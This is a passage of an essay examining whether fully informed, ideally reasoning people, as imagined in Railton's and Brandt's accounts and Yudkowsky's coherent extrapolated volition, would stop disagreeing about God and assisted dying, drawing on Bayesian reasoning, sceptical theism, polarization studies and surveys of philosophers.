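# Would full information dissolve disagreements rooted in religious and metaphysical belief?

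## What does it mean to ask what people would want if they knew everything relevant?

A full-information idealization defines what is good for a person, or what an artificial intelligence (AI) should do, by what that person would want if fully informed and reasoning well. Moral philosophers developed the idea as an account of an individual's good. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used it to propose that a very powerful AI should act on what humans would want if they knew more and thought better. Part of the appeal of both versions is that people who want incompatible things might want compatible ones if they were no longer wrong about the facts.

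Disputes over assisted dying, abortion, the treatment of animals and the use of dead bodies rest partly on metaphysical beliefs, which are beliefs about what fundamentally exists or what things fundamentally are. People differ over whether there is a God, whether anyone survives death, what makes someone the same person over time and which creatures are conscious. If enough information could settle these questions, the disputes about values might shrink or vanish.

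### Ideal advisers and informed desires

People often want something only because they are mistaken about it. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but does not know it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no mistakes in reasoning about how to achieve his ends. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, even though Lonnie finds them distasteful.

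In the general version, A is an actual person, and A+ is the same person with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knowledge of all the facts and laws of nature that bear on A's body, mind, history and circumstances. What is good for A is roughly what A+ would want himself to seek if he were to find himself in A's place. The definition refers to A's place because what A+ wants for himself might be useless to A. A+ presumably wants no more information, since he has it all, while A may badly need some. Railton also insists that facts about Lonnie's body and situation make clear liquids good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus's wish only tracks those facts.

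Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts and traces them back to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. (Whether the adviser has any authority over the person advised is a dispute of its own.)

Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), tests desires one at a time. Brandt called the test cognitive psychotherapy and described it, in a passage Sennett quotes in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, as "confronting desires with relevant information, by repeatedly representing it", vividly and at an appropriate time. Nothing else may influence the person, including someone's prestige, evaluative language, reward or punishment, or artificially induced moods. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment and irrational otherwise. Brandt accepted the surprising consequence that some desires learned firmly in early childhood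 might resist any amount of information and would therefore count as rational.

The economist John Harsanyi needed a similar idea for welfare economics, which usually measures what people want by what they choose. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he separates actual preferences from informed preferences, the ones a person would have with all the relevant information. He had called these "true preferences" in earlier work, and he thought ethics should count them instead of actual preferences.

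These writers do not all require the same information. Murphy (1999) points out that Sidgwick and Railton appeal to perfect or full information, whereas Brandt requires only established facts. Brandt's definition, which Velleman (1988) discusses, covers the science of the person's own day plus what publicly accessible evidence and logic support. The difference matters a good deal for a question on which the science of the day has no finding, but hardly at all for Lonnie, because any doctor could tell him about dehydration.

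### Basic and derived values

Lonnie wants milk because he cares about feeling better and believes that milk will help, so his wish for milk is a derived value. Feeling better is a basic value, something he cares about for its own sake. According to Sennett, Brandt tests for the difference by having the person put all thought of consequences out of mind and seeing whether the desire persists. Harsanyi similarly distinguished unreasoned preferences, which he connected with psychological learning, from reasoned ones, for which he offered what he called a factual-assumptions model.

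Information can clearly change derived values, because a desire that rests on a false belief loses its support when the belief is corrected, as Lonnie's would. Its effect on basic values is much less certain, since two people could agree on every fact and still care about different things. Railton did not assume that everyone has the same intrinsic interests. But he observed in a footnote that as people's beliefs become more similar, their desires tend to as well, and he suggested that fixing all of A+'s beliefs might go far towards fixing his desires.

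That footnote is probably the closest these accounts come to giving a reason to expect disagreement to fade. Railton's purpose was narrower. He wanted to show that there is a definite answer to what one idealized person would want, and he attached two conditions, each of which he called a big "if". The order in which the person learns things must not affect the outcome, and the description of the idealized person must settle everything that person believes. Someone who has a powerful religious experience before reading the arguments against God might well reach different conclusions from someone who reads the arguments first.

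### Fred, the diamond and coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but has not helped him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and "extrapolation" for the process of working out, from Fred as he is, what a better-informed Fred would want.

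Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to everyone at once. The AI would act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Fred and the boxes illustrate the first phrase. For the second, Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see a simpler way after another week's thought. The third covers desires that a person disowns. Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, yet he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he would be horrified by the plan if he had less hatred. Yudkowsky adds that people should have "grown up farther together", so that the AI models how they would influence one another rather than extrapolating each person in isolation.

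The rest of the formula deals with disagreement. If humanity's extrapolated wishes depend on decisions it has not yet made, the AI leaves the options open. If wishes conflict, the AI weighs them by number, strength and clarity, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. People's wishes about how to carry out the extrapolation also count.

Yudkowsky also names three ways an extrapolation can become untrustworthy. *Spread* is unpredictability in what the person would want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred would readily agree to a short-distance wish once it was explained to him, but he would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

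In a later statement of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI works out what people would want if they knew everything it knows and had considered all the arguments, then acts to whatever extent most of them would want the same things. The proposal does not assume they would agree on everything. If nearly everyone would want not to be killed by a runaway machine but people still differed over pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the deaths and not interfere with the toppings. So CEV could still work despite some lasting religious disagreement. But it would be harder for the AI to stay out of a dispute about who may end a life, because a law that permits assisted dying and a law that forbids it cannot both be in force in the same place.

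### A believer and an unbeliever on assisted dying

Suppose a believer opposes assisted dying because she holds that God made each human life and that it remains God's, so neither a patient nor a doctor may end it. An unbeliever supports assisted dying because he thinks a person's life belongs to nobody else, and that someone dying in pain may ask for help ending it.

On this description, her opposition is a derived value. It comes from a basic value, respect for what belongs to God, and a belief that there is a God to whom life belongs. His support also combines values with a belief. He cares about relieving suffering and about people directing their own lives, and he believes that no creator has a prior claim on those lives. If he learned that one did, he might change his mind. Information could therefore settle the dispute whether or not atheism is true, provided that one of them has a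 false belief and the disagreement depends on it.

It looks, then, as though one of them is in Fred's position. There are two large differences.

Fred and his friend agree in advance that opening the boxes would settle the matter. Arbital compares CEV to a similar case, in which two scientists put the mass of the electron at 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's number, or be happy with a compromise figure. Both might accept an AI that reasons by probability theory, prefers simpler hypotheses, and works out the mass for itself. The comparison works for people who share a method and disagree about its result, but the believer and the unbeliever have no agreed experiment. She may point to scripture, answered prayer or the order of the universe, and he to the suffering of children and the conflicts between rival revelations. Each can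 know all the other's evidence and still weigh it differently.

One problem Yudkowsky sees with giving Fred box A is that Fred will look inside and be disappointed. The believer's case also differs from Fred's because, if there is no God and no afterlife, the believer will never have the experience of finding that out.

The other difference is how much else depends on the belief. Correcting Fred's belief about the boxes leaves the rest of him unchanged. Someone who stops believing in God may have to rethink where the universe came from, what became of her dead parents, how far to trust the writers and teachers she grew up with, and why she should forgive people who have wronged her. Her views on marriage, money and burial may change along with her view of assisted dying. An unbeliever who became convinced that God exists would have just as much to rethink. In Yudkowsky's terms, the Fred who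 knows where the diamond is would be so close to the present Fred that we skip the extrapolation and simply say that Fred wants box B. We can't say as casually that a devout woman "really" wants what she would want as an atheist.

Yudkowsky thinks that humans dealing with one another should extrapolate each other's wishes only a short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He lets an AI extrapolate further because he thinks different precautions apply to it. Many believers have heard the arguments against God and still disagree, so extrapolating their wishes to atheism would need the greater latitude he gives an AI.

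### How many people this concerns

The latest global count, Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025), draws on more than 2,700 censuses, surveys and registers. In 2020, 75.8% of the world's people identified with a religion, down from 76.7% in 2010, and 24.2% identified with none. Christians made up 28.8%, Muslims 25.6%, Hindus 14.9%, Buddhists 4.1%, Jews 0.2% and followers of other religions 2.2%. The underlying figures are in Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues' *Dataset of Global Religious Composition Estimates for 2010 and 2020* (2025), which was expanded in February 2026 to include measures of religious diversity but still ends in 2020.

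These figures measure religious identification, not belief. Our World in Data, using the same source, reports that three-quarters of people are religious, meaning that they identify with a religion. A person may call herself a Christian and doubt that God exists, and Pew Research Center counts anyone who answers "nothing in particular" as unaffiliated, whatever that person believes. About 1.3 billion of the 1.9 billion unaffiliated people live in China, so the category is a poor guide to how many convinced atheists there are.

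Even so, no single group reaches 30% of humanity. Where the groups' teachings contradict one another, at most one can be right, so fully correcting everyone's beliefs would change a great many minds whichever group, if any, is right. How people divide also depends on the question. Christians, Muslims and Jews together make up 54.6% of humanity, and their traditions all teach that there is one God who created human life, which is most of what the believer needs for her argument about assisted dying.

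### The case for dissolution in five steps

Laid out in full, the argument that complete information would end the dispute between the believer and the unbeliever runs as follows.

1. Full information leads everyone to the same belief.
2. The standard of good reasoning favours no party.
3. The question has an answer.
4. Values depend on the belief and change with it.
5. The person has reason to accept the result as their own.

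All five are obviously true in Fred's case. Anyone who looks into the boxes sees the same thing, and all sides accept looking as a way to find out. The diamond is in one box or the other. Fred wanted box A only for the diamond, and he will be glad to be corrected.

With assisted dying, each step could fail on its own. The two might know all the evidence and arguments and still disagree about God. Or they might agree only because whoever designed the idealization had decided beforehand how much a religious experience or a sacred text counts as evidence, in which case that decision, rather than the information, would have settled the dispute. Some metaphysical questions may also have no factual answer for people to converge on, however much they know. One such question could be whether a patient with advanced dementia is still the person who once signed a request to die.

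Yudkowsky's own essay gives reason to doubt the fourth step. Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. In the extrapolation, he learns that such beings are a myth, but his wish to be free of hatred still grows stronger over the years. A believer who lost her faith might likewise keep her horror of assisted dying, either because she had come to hold it for its own sake or because she had always had other reasons for it, such as a fear that frail patients would feel pressed to ask. Railton says that logic may not require the ordinary adjustment of desire to belief, which may be "merely psychological". If so, how far values follow beliefs is a question about how people actually change.

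If the first four steps hold, the two idealized people agree, but this does not show that the actual believer should care what her idealized self thinks. She might regard a version of herself without faith as someone who has lost her way, and the unbeliever might think much the same of a converted version of himself. Only the fifth step would entitle anyone to act on the idealized agreement on their behalf.

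## Does full information contain the answer about God, or only the evidence?

"Fully informed" can mean two things. On the truth reading, a fully informed person holds every relevant true belief, whether or not evidence could establish it. On the evidence reading, she has all the evidence and arguments but must still draw her own conclusions. The difference matters a great deal for questions about God, though hardly at all for Fred's diamond.

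Yudkowsky's essay mostly follows the truth reading. The AI starts from a readout of Fred's brain and adds what Yudkowsky calls "other knowledge possessed by the FAI" (the friendly AI), such as which box contains the diamond. The essay treats Fred's belief in celestial beings the same way, since it describes no evidence that persuades him to give it up. Railton's adviser, who knows all the relevant facts, also fits the truth reading, while Brandt's reliance on publicly accessible evidence fits the evidence reading.

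On the truth reading, the believer and the unbeliever cannot disagree about God once both are idealized, because both would have the true belief about whether God exists. This agreement follows from the definition, so we can't infer from it what they would agree on. That isn't a problem for Railton, who wanted to explain what makes something good for a person, because an explanation can refer to facts that nobody knows. But an AI has to act, and to work out what the believer would want if she had the true belief about God, it must first know whether God exists so that it can put the right belief into its model of her.

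An AI that is unsure whether God exists could extrapolate her twice, once assuming God exists and once assuming God doesn't, and weight each result by how probable it thinks that assumption is. But then the outcome depends on the AI's own probability that God exists, which it must have reached from evidence like anyone else.

The evidence reading avoids this problem. An AI could give its models of both people every observation and argument, and let each model reach its own conclusion. Whether the models would then agree depends on how evidence changes belief.

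### Five observations

The standard account is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so odds of 2:1 correspond to a probability of 2/3. In the form that Climenhaga gives in *If We Can’t Tell What Theism Predicts*, with G for "God exists" and E for the evidence, the rule is:

P(G | E) / P(not-G | E) = P(G) / P(not-G) × P(E | G) / P(E | not-G)

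The left side is the odds that God exists, given the evidence. P(G) is the prior, the probability a person gives to God's existence before considering the evidence. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if God exists than if God does not.

Suppose the believer starts with a probability of 0.95 that God exists, or odds of 19:1, and the unbeliever with 0.01, or 1:99. They make five observations, each ten times likelier if God does not exist. Suppose also that once we fix whether God exists, no observation makes another more or less likely. We can then multiply the five likelihood ratios of 1/10 to get 1/100,000. The believer's odds fall to 19:100,000 and the unbeliever's to 1:9,900,000. If each observation is instead ten times likelier if God exists, both their odds rise.

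| Observations so far | Believer, evidence against God | Unbeliever, evidence against God | Believer, evidence for God | Unbeliever, evidence for God |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.0001 | 0.9995 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.00001 | 0.99995 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.0019 | 0.000001 | 0.999995 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.0000001 | 0.9999995 | 0.999 |

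In every row the believer's odds are still 1,881 times the unbeliever's. The evidence moves both people towards the same end of the probability scale, where a 1,881-fold difference in odds is a tiny difference in probability.

This assumes that they accept the same likelihood ratios. If the believer thinks that each of the five observations is equally likely whether or not God exists, her ratio is 1, and she stays at 0.95 however many observations of this kind she makes. The unbeliever still uses 1/10 and ends at about one in ten million. They have seen the same things and applied the rule correctly, yet they are slightly further apart than before.

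One of them may simply have the ratio wrong, depending on what probabilities are. Climenhaga says the probabilities in debates about God and evil are meant to be objective, in that they limit how confident it is rational to be. Another tradition, which he traces to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, treats probabilities as a person's own degrees of confidence. If the probabilities are objective, at least one of our two people has misjudged the evidence, and an ideal reasoner would correct the mistake. But the correction would come from the requirement to reason well, not from more information, and what that requirement involves is itself in dispute.

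### What the merging theorem guarantees

A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins seems to offer a stronger result. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, describes two people with different priors who watch the same stream of data indefinitely. If neither gives zero probability to a course of events that the other gives a positive probability, their forecasts of the entire future merge, meaning that the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero. Each can be certain, given their own prior, that this will happen.

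Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, says informally: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data". Being too opinionated is easier than it sounds. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair, and another is certain that it lands heads two times in three. Both think that any finite run of heads and tails could happen, but they will never agree, however many tosses they see, because each gives zero probability to the long-run share of heads that the other expects. Evidence also can't change the mind of someone who gives God's existence a probability of zero, since zero odds stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio.

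The theorem also covers only agreement in forecasts of what people will observe, and two people can share all of those forecasts while disagreeing about why the observations occur. For example, they might observe a long series of cases in which some apparently pointless suffering either occurs or does not. Both think it has an even chance of occurring each time if there is no God. If there is a God, the believer thinks the chance is still even, while the unbeliever thinks it is one in twenty.

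Before they look, the believer's forecast of suffering in the first case is 0.5, and the unbeliever's is 0.4955, because he gives God's existence only a 1% chance. If about half the cases involve suffering, his forecast rises to 0.5 and merges with hers, as the theorem implies. But her probability that God exists is still 0.95, while his is approaching zero. Neither of them ever makes a bad forecast that might suggest their view of what God would permit is mistaken.

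There is also a practical limit. The theorem describes an endless stream, and all the evidence that exists on a given date is finite.

### Should we expect to see God's reasons?

A believer would need some reason to think that suffering has a likelihood ratio of 1, or close to it. The best-known candidate is sceptical theism. Perrine and Wykstra (2017), in *Skeptical Theism*, identify two claims its defenders share: that if God exists, we should not expect to grasp God's purposes in allowing many of the evils we see, and that if this is so, a number of important arguments from evil fail.

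Wykstra was originally responding to an argument that the philosopher William Rowe published in 1979. Rowe described a fawn that is burned in a forest fire and dies after days of agony. He argued that because we can find no purpose that would justify God in allowing this, however hard we look, there probably is none. Wykstra replied with the case of a doctor who picks up a hypodermic needle from the floor, looks closely, sees no germs and concludes that there are probably none on it, though she couldn't have seen them even if they were there. He suggested that God's wisdom might stand to ours roughly as an adult's stands to that of a one-month-old baby, who could not be expected to work out why its parents allow it to suffer certain pains.

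Seeing no germs on the needle has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives the doctor no evidence about whether the needle is sterile. Likewise, if we would fail to see God's reason for the fawn's death whether or not there was one, our failure to see it is not evidence either way. But the fact that the fawn suffered at all is separate evidence, and the needle analogy does not show that its likelihood ratio is also 1.

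Paul Draper's argument, which Perrine and Wykstra also discuss, uses the pattern of pleasure and pain as evidence. He compares theism with the hypothesis of indifference, on which the condition of sentient beings on earth is not due to the goodwill or malice of any nonhuman person. Draper argues that indifference explains the pattern much better than theism does. Most pain helps animals to survive and reproduce, or is a side effect of natural selection, so it is unsurprising if nobody is looking after them, whereas we might expect a good God to avoid it as far as possible. Perrine and Wykstra think sceptical theism can accept that some features of evil lower the probability of God to some extent. A believer who agrees with them has a likelihood ratio below 1 and has to become less confident that God exists, though perhaps not by much.

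Peter van Inwagen makes a stronger reply to Draper. He suggests that any world with higher-level sentient creatures may have to either contain suffering comparable to ours or be massively irregular, which would be at least as bad a defect. Such creatures may also make possible some good that outweighs the suffering. If all this were true, the suffering would not be surprising even if God exists. Van Inwagen does not claim that it is true, only that we are in no position to judge how likely it is if God exists, and so cannot say how likely the suffering is either.

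This claim differs from saying that the ratio is 1, and it leaves the believer worse off. Climenhaga takes someone who starts at 9/10 for God and thinks the evils we observe have a probability of 1/1,000 if God exists and 1/10 if not. Her odds go from 9:1 to 9:100, a probability of about 0.08. Now suppose that, for all she can tell, the probability of these evils if God exists could be anything from 0 to 1. Her probability for God would be 0 at the lower end and 90/91, or about 0.989, at the upper end, and she can say only that it lies somewhere in between. Later evidence, such as religious experiences, can move the upper limit, but the lower limit stays at zero because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. Climenhaga concludes that anyone who takes this line should be agnostic. If he is right, the believer can't stay at 0.95 by pleading ignorance and needs a positive reason to think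 that a world with a God would contain suffering like ours.

According to Callahan's *On the Problem of Paradise* (2016), Benton, Hawthorne and Isaacs argue in *Evil and Evidence* (2016) that evil is evidence against God. A world without evil would presumably be excellent evidence for God, and if finding no evil would raise the probability that God exists, then finding some must lower it, at least slightly. Callahan questions the premise about a world without evil, and also points out that the conclusion applies only to someone who learns the bare fact that there is evil, perhaps from an oracle. We learn something more specific by looking at the world, and the argument does not by itself settle how that evidence bears on God.

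Rowe argued that the comparison with parents counts against Wykstra. A loving parent whose child must undergo a painful medical procedure stays with the child as much as possible, whereas God often seems absent when people suffer. Other critics say that if we cannot expect to understand God's reasons, even a world of endless torment for every creature would not count against God. Perrine and Wykstra reply that most of us could not judge a huge university's budget but would still recognize that it would be irresponsible to abolish the chemistry department and turn its laboratories into video arcades.

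So the believer can set her ratio at 1 for the suffering we know of without having to keep it there for any amount of suffering. These philosophers disagree about whether she should, and they know one another's arguments very well. We would need surveys to find out whether informed people in general divide in the same way. An argument that nobody has thought of yet might settle the ratio, but that would be surprising.

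### Evidence that only the dead could have

The theologian and philosopher John Hick thought that one observation, made after death, would decide the matter. In *Theology and Verification*, Hick (1960) imagines two men travelling along the only road there is. One believes that it leads to a Celestial City and treats its hardships as trials that the city's king has prepared for him. The other thinks it leads nowhere. They expect the same things around the next corner, but when they turn the last one, they will see which of them was right.

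Hick says that a theist and an atheist likewise need not expect different events in the course of history. The merging theorem therefore gives no reason to think that they will come to agree about God in this life. They do disagree about what comes after it.

Waking up after death would not be enough to settle whether God exists. Hick imagines a resurrected atheist who remarks that the universe is more complex than he had realized. In Hick's view, experiencing the fulfillment of God's purpose for us, together with communion with God as revealed in Christ, would remove rational doubt. People could verify an afterlife if there is one, but if there is none, nobody could ever observe that.

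On the truth reading, full information includes whether there is a Celestial City, since that is one of the facts. On the evidence reading, whether it does depends on whose evidence we count. If we count only what living people could gather, we leave out what the two travellers would see after the last corner, and they may go on disagreeing. The believer could fairly complain that the process leaves out the evidence that her religion says will settle the question.

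We might instead take full information to include a record of everything that anyone will ever experience. If Hick is right about the afterlife, the idealized unbeliever would then know what it is like to arrive in the City, and would presumably be convinced. If death is the end, the record would contain no experiences after death, and anyone who knew it was complete could conclude that there is no afterlife. But this has the same problem as the truth reading, because an AI compiling the record could not decide whether to include experiences of heaven unless it already knew whether anyone has them.

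Hick also considers the possibility that only people who already have faith could have the experience that verifies it. Someone can check whether there is a table in the next room by going in, but nobody has to, and God similarly might not force anyone to become aware of him. In that case a believer could have her faith confirmed and still be unable to prove it to an unbeliever, even after death. Hick did not insist on this, because he leaned towards the view that everyone will be saved. But if only believers could have the experience, an AI could not give an unbeliever all the evidence without first making him a believer.

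### When the same evidence drives people apart

In the examples so far, people have moved apart because they disagreed about how likely the evidence would be if God existed. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that people can move apart even when they agree on how every factor affects the evidence.

Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes the opposite. They judge chess by the same standards, but their beliefs about Smith can move in opposite directions because white's chance of winning depends on who is playing white as well as on who is better. If it depended only on who is better, and Alice and Bob agreed on the likelihoods, their beliefs would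 have to move in the same direction.

One of the studies that Jern and colleagues reinterpret is a 1975 experiment by the psychologist C. Daniel Batson. He had people with strong and weak Christian beliefs read a story in which church leaders covered up new evidence that Jesus was not the son of God. The less religious readers became less sure of their beliefs, and the more religious readers became surer. Batson suggested that the more religious readers were reacting defensively to a threat.

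Jern and colleagues offer an alternative in which nobody reasons badly. The additional factor is a worldview, Christian or secular. Someone with the Christian worldview gives a probability of 0.9 to Jesus being the son of God, and someone with the secular worldview gives 0.1. The evidence is a serious challenge to Christians' faith. If Jesus is not the son of God, such a challenge has a probability of 0.4 on either worldview. If he is, it has a probability of 0.6 on the Christian worldview, because Christians expect his followers to be tested, and only 0.01 on the secular one. Alice and Bob accept all these numbers. They differ only in the probability they give the Christian worldview, which is 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob.

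Before reading the story, Alice's probability that Jesus is the son of God is 0.82 and Bob's is 0.18. For Alice, averaging over the two worldviews, the challenge is about one and a half times as likely if Jesus is the son of God as if he is not, so her probability rises to 0.87. For Bob, the challenge is only about three-quarters as likely if Jesus is the son of God, so his probability falls to 0.14.

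The numbers are invented, and Jern and colleagues do not claim that Batson's readers reasoned this way. They also ran simulations with randomly chosen probabilities to see whether such cases were very rare. In the kinds of model that allow divergence, about 5% to 12% of trials produced it, depending on the model.

They then tested 417 people on an invented medical diagnosis. Participants saw how common four diseases were among patients with the same symptoms, then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, the sensible response was to dismiss the test that pointed to a rare disease and become surer of the original diagnosis. Of the participants who also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became surer, compared with 22% in a control group. Among those who did not have to choose, the most common response was to become less sure. Jern and colleagues call this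 "qualified support", which seems fair, since people can respond to mixed evidence in this way but many do not.

Their model also can't justify all polarization. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that standard Bayesian assumptions make predictable polarization irrational, whatever background beliefs people have. Alice can't know before reading the evidence that it will strengthen her faith, because she would then already have reason to be more confident. In the model, her confidence would have fallen from 0.82 to about 0.76 if she had heard of no challenge. Dorst rejects the standard assumptions because he thinks predictable polarization can be rational.

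What matters for an idealization is whether Alice and Bob continue to disagree as evidence accumulates. In the chess example they would not, because someone could tell them who was playing white. In the religious example, no one can look up which worldview is correct. Still, if we keep the same numbers and add a second independent challenge, Bob's probability rises to 0.20, slightly above where it began. After ten challenges, his is 0.86 and Alice's is above 0.99. On the secular worldview, challenges would hardly ever happen if Jesus were divine, so the run of challenges has made it too improbable to matter that the secular worldview is correct and Jesus is divine.

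That convergence depends on how probable a challenge is, on the Christian worldview, if Jesus is the son of God. If that probability is 0.4, the same as if he is not, Alice ends up at about 0.82 and Bob at about 0.10 however many challenges they hear of, and both give the next challenge a probability of almost exactly 0.4.

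## Do people who know more agree more about God?

No one is close to having all the evidence and arguments about God, so no study can observe what people would believe if they had them all. But researchers can check whether people agree more as they learn more. They can compare people who know more about the question with people who know less, or look for an event that made some people learn more than others like them.

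### What philosophers believe

Professional philosophers are an obvious group to ask, since they assess arguments for a living. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey invited 7,685 philosophers from departments around the world, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. On the question of God, 66.9% accepted or leaned towards atheism and 18.9% accepted or leaned towards theism. The other 14% gave a different answer, such as agnosticism.

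Specialists in the philosophy of religion, who presumably know the arguments about God best, mostly believe in God. Among survey respondents who chose either theism or atheism, 77.8% of specialists favoured theism, compared with 17.0% of other philosophers. Since three-quarters of the world's people identify with a religion, the low figure for other philosophers might suggest that learning to reason carefully about God leads people to atheism, but the specialists' answers count against this. The only other question that divided the two groups so sharply was why the universe seems finely tuned for life, which also bears on God. On that question, 73.7% of specialists favoured design as the explanation, against 12.5% of other philosophers.

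Three earlier surveys compared in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) show the same pattern. The 2020 percentages are a little high relative to the others because they leave out people who chose neither answer.

| Survey | Respondents | Theists among philosophers of religion | Theists among other philosophers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PhilPapers, 2009 | 931 | 72.3% | 11.6% |
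| De Cruz, 2014 | 518 | 60.5% | 15% |
| De Cruz and De Smedt, published 2016 | 802 | 73.1% | 23.9% |
| PhilPapers, 2020 | 1,785 | 77.8% | 17.0% |

Among philosophers who answered the PhilPapers Survey in both 2009 and 2020, the share favoring theism rose from 10.1% to 10.7%, and the share favoring atheism fell from 78.6% to 77.2%. Some may have changed their minds in opposite directions, leaving the totals almost the same, but the group was no closer to agreement after eleven more years of doing philosophy.

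### Selection or expertise

Specialists in philosophy of religion might believe in God because they understand the arguments better than other philosophers do, or believers might be more likely to enter the field. De Cruz points out in *Religious disagreement* that philosophy of religion is central to philosophy if theism is true, but matters about as much as the philosophy of music or sports if theism is false.

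De Cruz recruited the 518 philosophers in her 2014 survey through blogs and a mailing list. Only 17.6% said that their religious outlook had changed substantially since graduate school, and she concludes that the high proportion of theists among specialists is probably due to self-selection. Her percentages imply that more than half of the theists in the survey worked in philosophy of religion, while only about a tenth of the atheists did. (A survey about religious disagreement may itself have attracted believers, as she notes.)

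Someone could still have been persuaded as an undergraduate, before the period she asked about. In her 2018 study, she asked 139 philosophers of religion open questions about why they chose the field and whether their beliefs had ever changed. Of these, 43.9% cited upbringing, religious identity or religious experience as a reason for choosing the field, and 33.1% cited a philosophical interest in its questions. Seventeen had gone from religious belief to atheism or agnosticism, and thirteen had gone the other way. If specialists believed in God because they had learned the arguments, we would expect more of them to have moved towards belief than away from it.

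Individual accounts differ just as much. One man began to lose his faith in his second year at university, while reading David Hume's *Dialogues*, because he thought Hume had undermined every rational reason he had for believing. Another was an atheist who investigated many arguments on both sides and came to think the ones for God were better.

These are self-reports, and philosophers may like to think that arguments moved them when something else did. The study also misses anyone who left the field. A student who lost her faith might well have lost interest in the subject too and moved to another area of philosophy. If so, studying the arguments turns more people away from God than the figures show. Even so, I think selection probably explains most of the difference between specialists and other philosophers.

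If it does, neither majority is much of a guide to what fully informed people would believe. Most specialists were probably believers when they started, and many of the atheists elsewhere in philosophy may never have studied the best arguments for God. The division among the specialists is more informative, because they have spent years on the question and still disagree. In De Cruz's 2014 survey, 60.5% of them were theists, 22.7% atheists and 6.7% agnostics, and the rest held some other view.

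Philosophers do not seem to attribute their religious disagreements to one another's ignorance. De Cruz asked how often respondents regarded a philosopher with an incompatible religious view as an epistemic peer, meaning roughly someone in an equally good position to judge. The typical specialist answered 70–80% of the time, and the typical non-specialist 40–60%. Most respondents thought being a peer depended mainly on being equally thoughtful and attentive, and only 17% thought having the same evidence mattered most. Yet 72.7% of respondents said that if one person thinks there is a god and another thinks there is not, they cannot both be right. Many of these philosophers must therefore think that some careful people are mistaken about God.

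Theists and atheists may disagree partly because they give the same arguments different weight. De Cruz cites studies in which theists responded more favourably than atheists to arguments for God, and atheists rated arguments against God more highly. We would expect this if the two groups used different likelihood ratios, but it does not show whose ratios are wrong.

Philosophers of religion also fall short of full information. Of the 139 in the 2018 study, 80 were Christian theists, four were Jewish and one was Muslim. De Cruz says that most analytic philosophers, who dominate the discipline in English-speaking countries, work where Christian theism and scientific naturalism are the two main views, and rarely discuss alternatives such as pantheism. A specialist may know every reply to Rowe's fawn example but very little about Hindu arguments. The surveys therefore can't rule out that people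 who knew all the traditions equally well would agree.

### Education and wider gaps

Among non-philosophers, the best evidence on whether people who know more agree more concerns science. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, used the General Social Survey, a large, nationally representative survey of Americans, to study six disputed topics. They measured respondents' knowledge by their level of education, whether they had taken science courses in both high school and college, and their score out of 11 on a science test. Respondents also said whether their religion was liberal, moderate or fundamentalist.

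On human evolution, the Big Bang and stem cell research, the gap between religious liberals and fundamentalists was wider among people with more education, as was the gap between political liberals and conservatives. Among the 2,058 people who answered the evolution question, the odds of accepting that humans evolved fell with each step towards fundamentalism, and fell more steeply for those who had taken science courses. For that group, each step multiplied the odds by a factor 0.55 times as large as the factor for everyone else.

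People with higher science scores were still more likely to accept evolution and the Big Bang overall. The gap between two groups can widen while the average moves towards the scientific view, if one group changes its mind and the other doesn't. For example, a believer who gives the evidence a likelihood ratio of 1 will not change their mind, while an unbeliever who gives it more weight can.

Drummond and Fischhoff did not find that knowledge widened the gap over genetically modified foods or nanotechnology, which were controversial but had not become part of the wider religious and political conflict in America. They suggest that better-educated people may be more skilled at defending what they already believe, or that their confidence may grow faster than their knowledge. Educated people may also be more likely to know which side their own community has taken. None of these would be a good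 effect of information, and an ideal reasoner would be free of the first two.

But the study can't show whether education caused the wider gaps, as the paper stresses. The survey also can't distinguish someone who has never heard the evidence for evolution from someone who knows what biologists think but answers "false" because she rejects it. And since a person can accept evolution and believe in God, wider disagreement about evolution need not mean wider disagreement about God.

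### An extra year of school

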